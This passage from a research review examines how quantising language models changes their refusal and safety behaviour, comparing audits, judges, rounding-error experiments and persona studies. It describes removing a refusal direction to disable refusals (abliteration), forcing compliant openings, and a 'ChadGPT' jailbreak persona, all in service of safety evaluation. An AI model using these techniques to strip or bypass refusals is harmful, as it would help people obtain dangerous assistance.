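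The audit is also limited to models with at most seven billion parameters, single-turn conversations and prompts in English.

### Can the wording of refusals reveal a bad build?

Chat models often begin their refusals with the same few phrases. In builds that refused less, Kadadekar found that the remaining refusals were longer and opened in more varied ways. The Refusal Template Stability Index combines four changes from the original model into one score: the share of refusals that use the most common opening, the number of different openings divided by the number of refusals, the normalised entropy of the openings (which rises as refusals spread more evenly across them), and the average length of a refusal.

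score = sum of (weight × size of change, rescaled to run from 0 to 1)

Each feature's weight depends on how strongly it correlated with the loss of refusal across the 45 builds. In the GPTQ build of Llama 3.2 1B, the share of refusals with the most common opening fell by 33.5 percentage points and the average refusal grew by 68 tokens. The build's score was 0.43.

Kadadekar sends any build that scores 0.10 or more to full safety testing. This cutoff flagged all ten rows in the hidden-danger table and classified 23 of the 45 builds as low-risk. The result was the same when Kadadekar left out one build at a time, recalculated the weights from the others and scored the omitted build. But Kadadekar had already used the ten rows to choose the features and cutoff, so the index needs a test on new models. Even without this problem, detecting ten out of ten is compatible with a true detection rate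 of 72%.

The index may also have little practical benefit. It needs refusals from both the original and the build, and a developer who has collected replies to harmful requests could count the refusals instead. The index might help developers decide which builds to test more thoroughly.

### No method is safest for every model

Kharinaev and colleagues found that the best quantisation method depends on the model, so avoiding AWQ and GPTQ may not always be safer. The first version of their study compared four methods on Llama 3.1 8B, which has had safety training, and Mistral 7B v0.2, which they describe as unaligned. AWQ and QUIK both round weights to a regular grid, but QUIK leaves the most sensitive ones unrounded. QUIP# and AQLM encode groups of weights together, which works better at very low precision.

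They asked each build 1,067 questions that they had selected as likely to need a refusal. A language model, Gemma 2 27B, judged whether the replies were safe:

| Build | Safe replies, Llama 3.1 8B | Safe replies, Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 93.1% | 84.8% |
| 4-bit AWQ | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| 4-bit QUIK | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| 4-bit QUIP# | 84.4% | 79.5% |
| 2-bit AQLM | 89.0% | 77.9% |
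| 2-bit QUIP# | 84.3% | 70.1% |

At 4 bits, QUIK was the safest method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral. Llama's 2-bit AQLM build gave more safe replies than its 4-bit QUIP# build, so the number of bits alone didn't determine which build was safer.

The study only partly supports the idea that weakly aligned models lose more when compressed. Mistral lost more than Llama under both 2-bit methods (7 and 15 points against 4 and 9), but Llama lost more under AWQ and QUIP# at 4 bits. As with Claude and Nova Lite, the two models come from different companies, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of alignment.

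Unlike Kadadekar, Kharinaev and colleagues also used human labels. Five linguists rated replies from four versions of Llama and agreed with the Gemma judge 92% of the time. They rated 7.4% of replies from the original as unsafe, compared with 7.8% from the 4-bit QUIK build and 13.5% from the 2-bit QUIP# build. For comparison, a version whose tendency to refuse had been deliberately removed gave unsafe replies 37.0% of the time. The linguists also marked replies as errors if they were gibberish or repeated themselves, and the share of these rose from 0.7% in the original to 6.3% in the 2-bit build.

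The study later grew to 66 quantised variants. Kaya reports that this larger audit also found no method consistently safest.

### Many answers change even when the total does not

Audits also differ in temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. Many audits set it to zero, so that the model always picks the most probable token and the results are repeatable. Chat applications usually allow some randomness. *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) tested combinations of precision and temperature. This factorial design can show whether temperature matters more in a quantised build than in the original. Kaya contrasts the study with Kadadekar's, listing it among audits that found little change at 4 bits or found that models refused more.

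Randomness alone can change many individual replies. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen sent 876 harmful prompts to four models under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. Between 18% and 28% of the prompts got a refusal in some runs and compliance in others. A researcher who generates one reply to each prompt from the original model and one from a quantised build will therefore see many differences that quantisation did not cause.

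Even when Kaya removed randomness by always picking the most probable token, 8-bit builds of three small models changed the judged label for 3% to 10% of prompts in one test. A tiny change in the weights can change an early word, which then changes the rest of the reply. The overall rates of harmful replies moved by only about one percentage point, which can happen when about as many replies become safe as become unsafe.

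Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) found the same pattern in social bias. They tested 50 quantised models on 13 datasets, and up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased with no change in the overall bias score. Responses the model was uncertain about were 3 to 11 times as likely to switch as confident ones.

If an audit finds that 10% of labels change after quantisation, the quantised build behaves differently on those prompts, which may matter to a particular user. But it is less safe overall only if more labels change from safe to unsafe than the reverse. The best audit tests both versions on the same prompts, reports the net change, and compares it with the change from an 8-bit build or a second random run.

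A model can lose refusals even when its weights are untouched, because many serving programs quantise the key-value cache, a store of intermediate results that the model reuses as it writes. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou quantised only this cache in 11 models with up to 72 billion parameters. Mistral 7B lost 15.2% of its refusals, although a standard measure of how well it predicts text worsened by only 3%. Temperature doesn't seem to explain the large losses, since sampling at a temperature of 0.6 changed the rate of lost refusals by less than 5 points in four of the models.

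### Why do the audits disagree?

Kaya reports that Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) studied 16 models in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them* and found that quantisation shrinks decision margins, such as the lead of a refusal over an answer, instead of adding random noise. They also found that the effect varies with the kind of decision. Because models differ in how firmly they refuse, the same method could affect refusals more in a model that refuses by a narrow margin.

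But the model can't be the whole explanation, because audits of the same model have found different results. In Kadadekar's audit, the refusal rate of Llama 3.2 3B fell by 23 points with AWQ and 21 points with GPTQ. When Kaya tested the same model on jailbreaks, the AWQ build's compliance rate changed by 1 point from the original's, and the GPTQ build complied 5 points less often. Kaya used different quantisation software, prompts and judge, any of which could matter. Kaya's explanation is that two builds with the same method and number of bits can have different rounding errors. An experiment with artificial errors of the same size supports this.

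The prompts matter as well. Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, tested Qwen3 4B on several kinds of task, with 300 prompts for each. They compared the 16-bit model with an 8-bit build, an AWQ build and a simpler 4-bit build called INT4:

| Build | Complied with harmful requests | Complied with requests to deceive | Correct on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 14.7% | 42.7% | 51.5% |
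| 8-bit | 13.3% | 47.0% | 50.8% |
| 4-bit AWQ | 11.0% | 45.3% | 50.3% |
| 4-bit INT4 | 19.0% | 53.7% | 51.9% |

On harmful requests, AWQ made the model slightly safer and INT4 made it slightly less safe, but both changes are small enough to be chance. The 11-point rise in deception under INT4 is less likely to be chance, and an audit that used only harmful requests would miss it. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that requests to deceive are often morally ambiguous and that quantisation affects subtle judgements more than clear ones.

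TruthfulQA is the closest these audits come to measuring sycophancy. The alignment floor study took its false claims from the same benchmark, but the audits' multiple-choice questions don't include a user who insists on the wrong answer. The stable scores in the last column suggest that quantisation left the model's knowledge of common misconceptions mostly intact. They don't measure whether a 4-bit build gives in more easily to a confident user.

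Some tests can't detect a loss of refusal. Kharinaev and colleagues also gave their models SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of knowledge about safety. The normal version of Llama 3.1 8B and the version without refusals both scored 73.9%. A quantised build could therefore have the same score as its original and still comply with far more harmful requests.

The choice of judge can change the size of a measured effect and sometimes create one. In one of Kaya's tests, a 4-bit build of Qwen2.5 3B gave harmful replies more often than the original. The increase was 6 points according to a language-model judge and 19 points when Kaya labelled the replies by hand, though the second estimate was very uncertain. Most of the disagreement was about replies that reached the length limit. Kaya counted a reply as harmful once it had clearly begun to help, while the language-model judge usually did so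 only if the reply contained the harmful content itself.

A different error occurs when a judge counts incoherent replies as fulfilled requests. Agnihotri and colleagues also tested the smaller Qwen3 1.7B. According to their judge, the INT4 build fulfilled 77.6% of harmful requests, up from 56.7% for the original, but 42% of the build's replies were incoherent by a simple test for repeated phrases, up from 3%. The two INT4 figures add up to 119.6%, so at least 19.6% of the replies must have been both incoherent and judged to fulfil the request. In one example, the model answered a request for an insult with a loop of sentences about "insinuations". Fulfilled requests rose by 20.9 points, so incoherent text, rather than weaker safety behaviour, could account for nearly all of the rise. A separate category for errors, like the one in the human ratings by Kharinaev and colleagues, avoids this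 problem.

### Results at 8, 4 and 2 bits

The recent audits find no clear loss of safety at 8 bits. Judged refusal changed by at most 2.6 points in Kadadekar's four Q8_0 builds. None of Kaya's 8-bit builds showed a significant change after correction for multiple tests. Agnihotri and colleagues measured slightly more compliance with harmful requests in the 8-bit build of Qwen3 1.7B and slightly less in that of Qwen3 4B, but both changes are within what we would expect by chance. Most of these models are small, but 8-bit rounding introduces little error, so a large effect in bigger models would be surprising.

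At 4 bits, the effect on refusal depends on the build, so users can't tell from a 4-bit file's label how well it refuses. Losses are more common than gains. Five of the six 4-bit builds tested by Kharinaev and colleagues gave fewer safe replies than their originals, and the sixth improved by only 0.2 points. Q4_K_M has the best record. It changed judged refusal by no more than 3 points in Kadadekar's six models, and Kaya found no significant change in the two models tested in that format. Results for AWQ and GPTQ range from slightly more refusal to a loss of 68 points, but the worst figures come from a single audit with the software problem described above.

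Safety losses are common at 2 bits but vary widely. All four 2-bit builds in the study by Kharinaev and colleagues were less safe than their originals, by 4 to 15 points, and Kadadekar rejected three of six Q2_K builds. Small models seem to be at most risk. *Quantization Breaks the Format* (Kaya, Park, Kim and Lee, 2026) tested GGUF builds by writing the first words of a compliant answer into the model's own turn, and the failures at 2 bits were concentrated in the smallest models. Some of these builds also produce broken text, so a researcher has to check whether a reply that isn't a refusal actually helps the user do harm.

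## Why does rounding change refusal in some builds and not in others?

If the software and the prompts are the same, a build differs from its original only in its rounding error, so any change in refusal must come from that error. It could happen in three ways:

- Rounding makes the model worse at everything, including refusing. The builds that lose the most general ability should then also lose the most refusal.
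- Refusal is fragile, so any disturbance of that size weakens it. Random noise of the same size should then have the same effect as rounding.
- The effect depends on the specific pattern of the rounding error. Two builds with equally large errors could then change by different amounts, or in opposite directions.

Two findings from 2024 about how chat models refuse made fragility a natural suspicion.

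### The refusal direction

As a model processes a prompt, each layer computes a list of intermediate values, called activations, for every token. We can treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and some concepts seem to correspond to directions in that space. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a direction corresponding to refusal in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters.

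They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, just before the reply begins. The direction is a difference between two averages:

refusal direction = average activation on harmful instructions - average activation on harmless instructions

This gives one candidate for each layer and token position. Arditi and colleagues kept the candidate that best controlled refusal on another 32 instructions of each kind.

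When researchers removed the part of every activation that lies along the refusal direction, models that normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests began to answer them. When they added the direction instead, models refused harmless requests. One declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Editing the weights can make the removal permanent, a method people call abliteration.

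Later work found a more complicated mechanism. According to a summary in *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that a model represents the harmfulness of a request separately from its decision to refuse. A jailbreak can therefore suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports different directions for 11 categories of refusal, but steering a model along any of them has a similar effect in practice. The model refuses more harmful requests and also more harmless ones.

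### Refusal in the first few tokens

Qi and colleagues found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. A model that begins with an apology will almost always go on to refuse, but if the reply begins with agreement, the training has much less influence on what follows.

The model may still detect harm at that point. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of a reply and reads the model's activations there. These activations separate harmful replies from harmless ones, and do so more clearly the longer the reply has run. Different training can also make refusal persist further into a reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged form of preference training that suppressed unsafe text between tokens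 20 and 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as the standard form.

Rounding disturbs almost every weight in the model. Even a small disturbance might disrupt refusal if refusal depends on a few early tokens and something close to a single direction.

### Does any disturbance weaken refusal?

In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that rounding often changes refusal. They quantised Llama 3 8B and, separately, added random noise to its weights. The table gives the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe reply, and the model's perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text.

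| Version of Llama 3 8B | Perplexity | Unsafe replies |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.3 | 10.7% |
| 4-bit weights | 9.0 | 21.0% |
| Weakest weight noise | 10.4 | 14.7% |
| Strongest weight noise | 20.8 | 16.7% |

Every disturbance made the model less safe, as expected if safety is fragile. But 4-bit rounding did the least damage to perplexity and the most to safety. The weakest noise also affected the study's two other safety measures less than rounding did, although the strongest noise affected them more. This suggests the amount of general damage doesn't determine how much refusal is lost.

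The same team's results for Qwen2 7B are less consistent with fragility. The 4-bit build gave slightly fewer unsafe replies than the original (27.7% against 29.7%), and the weight noise raised the rate at two strengths and lowered it at the third. When the team also quantised the activations to 4 bits, Qwen2 stopped producing meaningful text. A classifier found almost no harmful content in the replies, but a search for refusal phrases counted every reply as a successful attack.

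Liu and colleagues did not match the size of their noise to the size of the rounding error, so they can't separate the effect of the error's size from the effect of its pattern. Kaya designed an experiment in November 2026 to separate them.

### Two shifts in opposite directions

Kaya tested three small chat models: Qwen2.5 3B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B. The main 4-bit builds came from mlx-lm, a program for running models on Apple computers. By default, it divides the weights into groups of 64 and rounds each weight to the nearest level for its group. Each build received the same prompts as its 16-bit original and always picked the most probable next token.

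Kaya tested the models in two settings. In the forced start, Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to each of 562 harmful requests and the model continued from there, which tests how easily it recovers after refusal has failed. The openings came from an abliterated copy of the same model, and every build of that model got the same ones. In the free start, which is closer to ordinary misuse, the model wrote the whole reply to each of 400 jailbreak prompts.

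Kaya used the 8-bit builds as a baseline because they changed 3% to 10% of the judge's labels without significantly changing the rate of harmful replies. At most 35% of the 8-bit builds' forced-start replies matched the original's word for word.

Kaya therefore tested whether the 4-bit builds changed more labels in one direction than the other. In the forced start, the judge gave different labels to the original Qwen2.5 3B and its 4-bit build on 101 of the 562 requests. The 4-bit build gave the harmful reply on 68 of these and the original on 33. If rounding only changed labels at random, we would expect a nearly even split.

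These are the changes in the rate of harmful or compliant replies at 4 bits, in percentage points, according to the language-model judge:

| Setting | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced start | 0.0 | +6.2 | -1.6 |
| Free start | -10.3 | -2.3 | +3.8 |

Only two of the six changes are significant after correction for multiple tests, and they go in opposite directions. Qwen2.5 continued harmful replies more often (24.2%, up from 18.0%), while Llama complied with fewer jailbreaks (34.8%, down from 45.0%). In Kaya's own labels, the rise for Qwen2.5 is 19.4 points, with a 95% interval from 6.0 to 33.4, so they are better evidence that the rate rose than of how much it rose.

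The Qwen3 results show why the separate test prompts were necessary. On an earlier set of 200 jailbreaks, the 4-bit build's compliance rate was 10 percentage points higher than the original's. On the 400 new prompts, it was 3.8 points higher.

Llama's 4-bit build also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, up from 9.5% to 15.2%, although it refused plain harmless requests about as often as before. It seems to have become more likely to refuse prompts written in that style, and did not get better at recognising harm. The comparison on harmless requests was exploratory and was not corrected for multiple tests.

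Llama's shift also depended on whether the model wrote its own opening. When Kaya ran the same jailbreak prompts with a generic agreeable opening already in place, the difference between the 4-bit build and the original almost vanished (-1.3 points). Rounding seems to have affected how Llama began its replies, which fits the finding that refusal depends on the first few tokens. Qwen2.5's shift was large only when at least a couple of tokens were forced. With no forced opening, its rate of harmful replies rose only from 1.6% to 4.3%.

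### Do the builds just lose ability?

Kaya measured ability by the probability each build assigns to the original model's replies to 200 harmless prompts. If loss of ability caused the shifts, the builds that lost the most ability should have shifted most.

The builds that lost the most from rounding did not shift the most. Llama lost the least of the three models at 4 bits, about a quarter of what Qwen2.5 lost, but had the largest shift in the free start. Among the Qwen2.5 builds, the one in a 4-bit format called MXFP4 lost the most, but its rate of harmful replies in the forced start barely changed (-0.7 points). The three builds with the default type of rounding lost less and shifted by 4 to 8 points.

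This is fairly strong evidence against a simple loss of ability, but the measure is narrow. Kaya didn't test reasoning or knowledge, and a build could get worse at judging requests while still predicting harmless text almost as well as before.

### Does the size of the error explain the shifts?

To separate fragility from pattern, Kaya made artificial versions of the rounding error, added each one to the original 16-bit weights, and repeated the tests. For a weight of 0.12 that rounding turns into 0.10, an error of -0.02, the versions work as follows:

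- The mirrored error has the opposite sign, so the weight becomes 0.14.
- The scaled errors are half or twice the real one, so the weight becomes 0.11 or 0.08.
- The shuffled error keeps the same set of errors within each group of 64 weights but assigns them to different weights.
- The Gaussian error replaces them with random noise from a bell curve, scaled to the same total size in each row of weights.

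Kaya ran the full set of versions only where a model had shifted:

| Error | Qwen2.5 3B, forced start | Llama 3.2 3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit build | +6.2 | -10.3 |
| Mirrored | -3.0 | +3.7 |
| Half size | +2.7 | -5.8 |
| Double size | +10.7 | -17.8 |
| Shuffled (three builds) | +2.7, -1.8, +0.9 | -7.3, -1.0, -6.0 |
| Gaussian (three builds) | +2.0, +1.1, -2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |

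As a check, Kaya also added the unmodified rounding error to the 16-bit weights. This reproduced both shifts (+4.8 and -10.7), so they come from the rounding error, not from the software that runs 4-bit files.

The six shuffled and Gaussian builds averaged shifts in refusal of +0.4 points in Qwen2.5 and -1.1 in Llama, both compatible with zero. This suggests that the size of the rounding error alone doesn't explain the real build's shift. The mirrored error is a more direct test because it moves every weight exactly as far as rounding does, but in the opposite direction. The estimated shift changed sign in both models, whereas a fragile mechanism should break whichever way the weights move. Neither mirrored result is significant alone, though each differs clearly from the real build's.

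As the rounding error went from mirrored to half-size, real and then doubled, Qwen2.5's harmful replies rose and Llama's compliance fell, both in nearly straight lines. Such a regular trend is unlikely to come from an accident of how one build breaks ties between words. In Llama, the half-size error cut compliance by 5.8 points but hardly changed how well the model predicted text, so a developer who checked only text prediction could easily miss the shift.

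The mirrored results also allow a rough estimate of how much of each shift depends on the sign of the error:

part that reverses = (real shift - mirrored shift) / 2

part that does not = (real shift + mirrored shift) / 2

The shift in refusal has a part that reverses and a part that does not. These are 4.6 and 1.6 points for Qwen2.5, and -7.0 and -3.3 points for Llama. Fragility could account for the part that does not reverse, so it might explain up to a third of the shift in Llama.

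Llama may tend to refuse more under some kinds of rounding, whatever the exact pattern of errors. Its three shuffled builds all complied less often than the original, with an average drop about half the size of the real one. MXFP4, whose rounding error is almost unrelated to the default one, lowered compliance by 16.0 points. With only three shuffled builds, it's hard to tell whether this tendency exists.

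It is also hard to call the shifts "specific" to the rounding error because Kaya chose these two cases for their large shifts, so we should expect the real error to look extreme next to random ones. In Llama, the six random builds have a standard deviation of about 5 points, and the real build is a little under two standard deviations from their average. Kaya's confidence intervals account for the choice of prompts but not for the small number of random errors. The results are compatible with ordinary rounding acting like any other disturbance, which can push a model either way. Even then, rounding would not weaken refusal uniformly, and each build would still need its own test.

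Related work supports the idea that the decisions that change are the narrow ones. According to Kaya's summary, Razan and Shivam (2026) compared random noise with real 4-bit errors and found that noise predicted too few changes in the first token. The refusals that broke were the weakest in the original model.

### Why did the same model give such different results under AWQ?

With AWQ, Llama 3.2 3B's refusal rate fell by 22.7 points in Kadadekar's audit, but its compliance with Kaya's jailbreaks hardly changed (+1.0 point, with an interval from -3.0 to +4.8).

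Several differences could explain this:

- The two AWQ builds came from different programs and may have used different samples of text, so they probably contain different rounding errors.
- Kaya used jailbreak prompts, and the original already complied with 45% of them. Kadadekar measured direct refusal of harmful requests, where a model that starts with a high refusal rate has more to lose.
- Kaya's judge asked whether the reply did what the user wanted. Kadadekar's figure seems to come from a search for refusal phrases, which counts an evasive or broken reply as a loss of refusal.
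- Kaya ran the original and the AWQ build in the same program with the same formatting. Kadadekar may have used different programs for the two.

Differences in rounding error probably don't fully explain the results. Kadadekar's GPTQ build of Llama lost almost as much refusal as the AWQ build, although the two methods produce different errors. Kaya's GPTQ build, however, complied less often than the original model. This suggests that the studies differ systematically, perhaps in formatting or scoring. A researcher could check by running both studies' AWQ builds on both sets of prompts, with the same program and judge.

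In Kaya's study, AWQ reproduced the shift in Qwen2.5 (+4.8 points) but not the one in Llama, and Q4_K_M shifted neither model significantly. Q4_K_M stores slightly more bits per weight than the default build, but this doesn't explain the result for Qwen2.5, because another build with the same number of bits per weight still shifted by 4.1 points.

### What happens inside the model?

If rounding damaged the refusal mechanism, we might expect the refusal direction to change. Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, recalculated this direction in compressed versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They compared it with the original using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones.

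The similarity was at least 0.99 in every 8-bit and AWQ build, and the best direction still came from the same layer and token position. Removing it still disabled refusal, and adding it still caused refusal. Pruning, which compresses a model by setting some weights to zero, lowered the similarity much more, to between 0.34 and 0.90.

Chhabra and Khalili conclude that quantised models stay safer than pruned ones because their refusal direction stays similar to the original's. But they report attack success rates only for the original and pruned models, so they don't show how safe their quantised builds were. Kadadekar's audit suggests that a similar direction doesn't guarantee that a model will keep refusing. The similarity stayed above 0.97 in every AWQ and GPTQ build, including those whose refusal rate fell by more than 50 points. If formatting caused part of those drops, a nearly unchanged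 direction would be less surprising.

A model can keep the same refusal direction and still refuse less. Cosine similarity compares only the directions, but refusal also depends on how far a prompt moves the model's activations along that direction and how far they must move to trigger a refusal.

Kaya therefore measured how far each build's activations lay along the original refusal direction when it began to write. The results partly fit the shifts in behaviour. The 4-bit Qwen2.5's activations moved away from refusal, and the mirrored build's moved slightly towards it. In Llama, the real error moved the activations towards refusal and the mirrored error moved them away, as the behaviour would suggest.

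However, the measurement can't predict which builds will shift in behaviour. MXFP4 and one of the Gaussian builds moved Qwen2.5's activations nearly as far from refusal as the default build did, but they didn't make the model more harmful. The default build moved the activations even further in the free start, where its behaviour didn't change significantly. In Llama, the doubled error produced the most refusals but moved the activations away from refusal.

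Kadadekar found that the neurons that respond most differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much quantisation error as other neurons, so rounding could plausibly change refusal by affecting them. This difference appeared in builds generally, so it did not distinguish the dangerous ones.

*Silent Alarm* measures whether a model detects danger in a request before it starts its reply. The method estimates which words the model is ready to produce and counts those about danger, illegality or refusal. The score is the probability that a harmful request gives a higher count than a harmless request that sounds alarming. Chance is 0.5, and most of the original models scored above 0.97.

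At 8 bits, the score changed by at most about 0.01 in all six models. At 4 bits, it fell from 0.895 to about 0.854 in Qwen3 1.7B, but by less than 0.01 in the 4B and 8B models from the same family. In all three, words about complying became relatively more common on harmful requests. The researchers consider this shift the main weakness of quantised models, but the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe reply did not rise at 4 bits. It stayed the same in the 4B model and fell slightly in the other two.

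Most of these models therefore still seem to recognise danger after 4-bit rounding. Rounding can change whether they then refuse, and developers still have to read the replies to find out, because so far no internal measurement shows this reliably.

### What does this imply for personas?

In Kaya's results, rounding did not consistently weaken refusal. It made one model more likely to continue harmful replies and another less likely to comply with jailbreaks, and it had no significant effect on the third. Because weaker refusal would leave a persona less resistance to overcome, a persona might change one 4-bit build more than its original and another build less.

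The results give some reason to expect rounding and persona prompts to interact. The effect of rounding on Llama depended on whether the model wrote its own opening, and a persona prompt often changes how a reply opens. A cheerful persona that begins every answer with enthusiasm could hide a change in refusal caused by rounding, or reveal one that doesn't appear without the persona.

Kaya also tested whether 4-bit rounding changed compliance more on rewritten SORRY-Bench requests than on plainly worded ones. This comparison has the same structure as a test for an interaction between quantisation and a persona, although rewording a request isn't the same as giving the model a character. The six estimates ranged from -2.3 to +5.0 points, and none differed significantly from zero, but the intervals were wide enough to allow interactions of several points in either direction.

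Models also differ in how much a system prompt affects refusal, even when their weights have changed in the same way. After Arditi and colleagues edited the refusal direction out of Llama 2 7B, attacks succeeded on 79.9% of harmful requests without the model's default system prompt, but on 22.6% with it. For Qwen 7B, edited in the same way, the system prompt made little difference (74.8% without it and 79.2% with it). A persona prompt usually goes in the system prompt, so its effect on a damaged model may depend heavily on the model family.

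None of these experiments measured sycophancy, which may not depend on the refusal direction at all.

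## Does quantisation make a model easier to move with a persona?

Nobody seems to have tested this directly, and searches on arXiv found no such study. A direct test would measure a persona's effect on refusal or sycophancy in a quantised build and subtract its effect in the original. Kaya reviews many audits of quantised models but doesn't describe any of them as using personas. Kaya also found that a 4-bit Llama 3.2 3B complied less often than its original, but that test used jailbreak prompts in the user's message.

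Two studies come close to answering this question. In one, models at 16, 4 and 2 bits take on a personality type and fill in a questionnaire. The other prompts models to lie. Both mainly measure how well a quantised model follows a persona rather than how safe it remains under one.

### Following a persona and losing safe behaviour

A model follows a persona if it behaves like the character in the prompt. It loses safe behaviour under a persona if it refuses fewer harmful requests or agrees with more false claims than it would without one. The claim about compressed models concerns this loss of safe behaviour, usually as a side effect, such as when a developer asks for an enthusiastic assistant and gets one that also agrees with false claims.

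A model can follow a persona closely and become safer. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, a "Safety Monitor" persona made models refuse more attacks. In one example, a jailbreak prompt instructs Qwen2.5 7B never to apologise and to play "ChadGPT", a character with no restrictions. The model plays the character without the safety persona but refuses with it. The developer and the attacker each supply a persona here, so a model that became better at following personas might follow either one more closely.

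A model can also behave less safely without following the persona. In the alignment floor study, Nova Lite scored lower on neuroticism when given the neuroticism persona, but its sycophancy rose, which a personality questionnaire alone would not have shown.

"Easier to change with a persona" can mean that a quantised model acts more like its assigned character, which a developer might welcome, or that its safety behaviour changes more. Evidence that a model acts more like its character doesn't establish that its safety behaviour changes more.

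### Sixteen personality types at three precisions

In *When Personality Meets Quantization*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six open chat models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They used the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI), which sorts people into 16 four-letter types. The letters stand for extraversion (E) or introversion (I), intuition (N) or sensing (S), feeling (F) or thinking (T), and judging (J) or perceiving (P).

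Each persona prompt told the model that it was a human with one of the 16 types. It also described that type's strengths, typical careers, relationships and behaviour under stress. The model then read 60 statements, such as "You regularly make new friends", and chose one of seven answers to each, from "agree" to "disagree". The answers score from +3 to -3, and a total for each pair of letters decides which one the model gets:

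total = sum of (direction × answer score)

The direction is +1 if agreeing supports the first letter and -1 if it supports the second. A positive total gives the first letter and a negative total the second. Eleven of the 60 statements belong to a fifth scale that the four-letter type leaves out, so each letter depends on 12 or 13 answers.

The table shows for how many of the 16 personas the model's questionnaire type matched the type in the prompt. A model that always came out as the same type, whatever the persona, would score 1.

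| Model | 16-bit original | 4-bit GPTQ | 4-bit AWQ | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 6 | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 13 | 12 | 10 | 1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 13 | 13 | 12 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1 | 9 | 10 | 2 |

In the four smaller models, 4-bit quantisation made little difference to how well the persona worked. Llama 3.1 8B matched slightly more types after quantisation, and Qwen2.5 14B matched fewer. Together, the four models matched 39 of 64 requested types at 16 bits, 39 with GPTQ and 37 with AWQ.

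Small differences in these counts mean little. The AWQ build of Llama 3.1 8B matched one more type than the original but got fewer individual letters right (52 of 64, against 54). A wrong type counts as one miss, however many of its letters are wrong. When the prompt asked for an ISFP, for example, the original came out as INFP, with one wrong letter, and the AWQ build came out as ENFJ, with three.

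### Why did the two largest models change so much?

At 16 bits, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B scored as ENFJ under all 16 personas. Their 4-bit versions matched the requested type for 9 to 12 of the 16 personas. Fu and colleagues conclude that large models are robust to persona prompts and that quantisation reduces this robustness. If they are right, this is the best available evidence that quantisation makes a model follow personas more closely.

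The builds' mistakes are a reason for doubt. GPTQ and AWQ produce different rounding errors, but the two 4-bit builds of Llama 3.1 70B gave the same type as each other under every persona, including the four where they missed the requested type. For example, both came out as ESTJ when asked for ENTJ, and as ISTJ when asked for ISTP. The 2-bit build, which uses a third method, agreed with them on 14 of the 16 personas. Mistakes shared by several approximate copies of a model probably come from the original, but the original gave a different type from the 4-bit builds under 15 of the 16 personas.

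Both large originals also get ENFJ without a persona, so their results are what we would see if the persona text had never reached them. Size doesn't easily explain these results. The 14B and 24B originals matched 13 types each, so the ability to follow a persona would have to improve up to 24 billion parameters and then vanish by 70 billion.

A fault in how the researchers ran the two largest originals could explain this pattern. However, Fu and colleagues report that personas affected the certainty of answers in the other models much as they did in Llama 3.1 8B. If that includes the large originals, the persona text must have reached them. The researchers don't propose a mechanism for the jump. Comparing each original's 60 answers with and without a persona would show whether the prompt had any effect, since answers can change while the four-letter type stays the same.

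According to the study's abstract, 4-bit quantisation largely preserves personality structure. This fits the results for the four smaller models, where the GPTQ builds matched their originals' personality type on 57 of 64 prompts and the AWQ builds on 53. But the 4-bit builds of the two largest models matched their originals on one or two prompts out of 16. Until someone repeats the test on the large models, the results from the smaller ones are the safer guide, and they don't suggest that 4-bit quantisation makes personas more powerful.

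### Damage can weaken a persona

Four of the six 2-bit builds almost stopped responding to the persona. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B came out as ENFJ under all 16 prompts, and Mistral Small 24B did so under 12. Qwen2.5 72B came out as either ENFJ or ENTJ regardless of the prompt. Matches fell from 13 to 1 in the 14B and 24B models.

The 2-bit Llama builds did better, and the compression method may be one reason. The study's list of downloads shows that both used AQLM with an extra tuning step, whereas the other four 2-bit builds were in GPTQ format. Since the methods also differ by model family, the study can't separate the effect of the method from that of the family.

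A build that no longer follows instructions well may show a small persona effect because it ignores the persona, not because its safety training still works. In an invented example, a persona raises unsafe replies from 10% to 30% in the original model, while a badly damaged build gives unsafe replies 50% of the time with or without the persona. The persona's effect is 20 points smaller in the damaged build, an interaction of -20 points, yet that build is much less safe. More compression therefore does not necessarily make a model easier to change with a persona.

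### Why the questionnaire is weak evidence about safety

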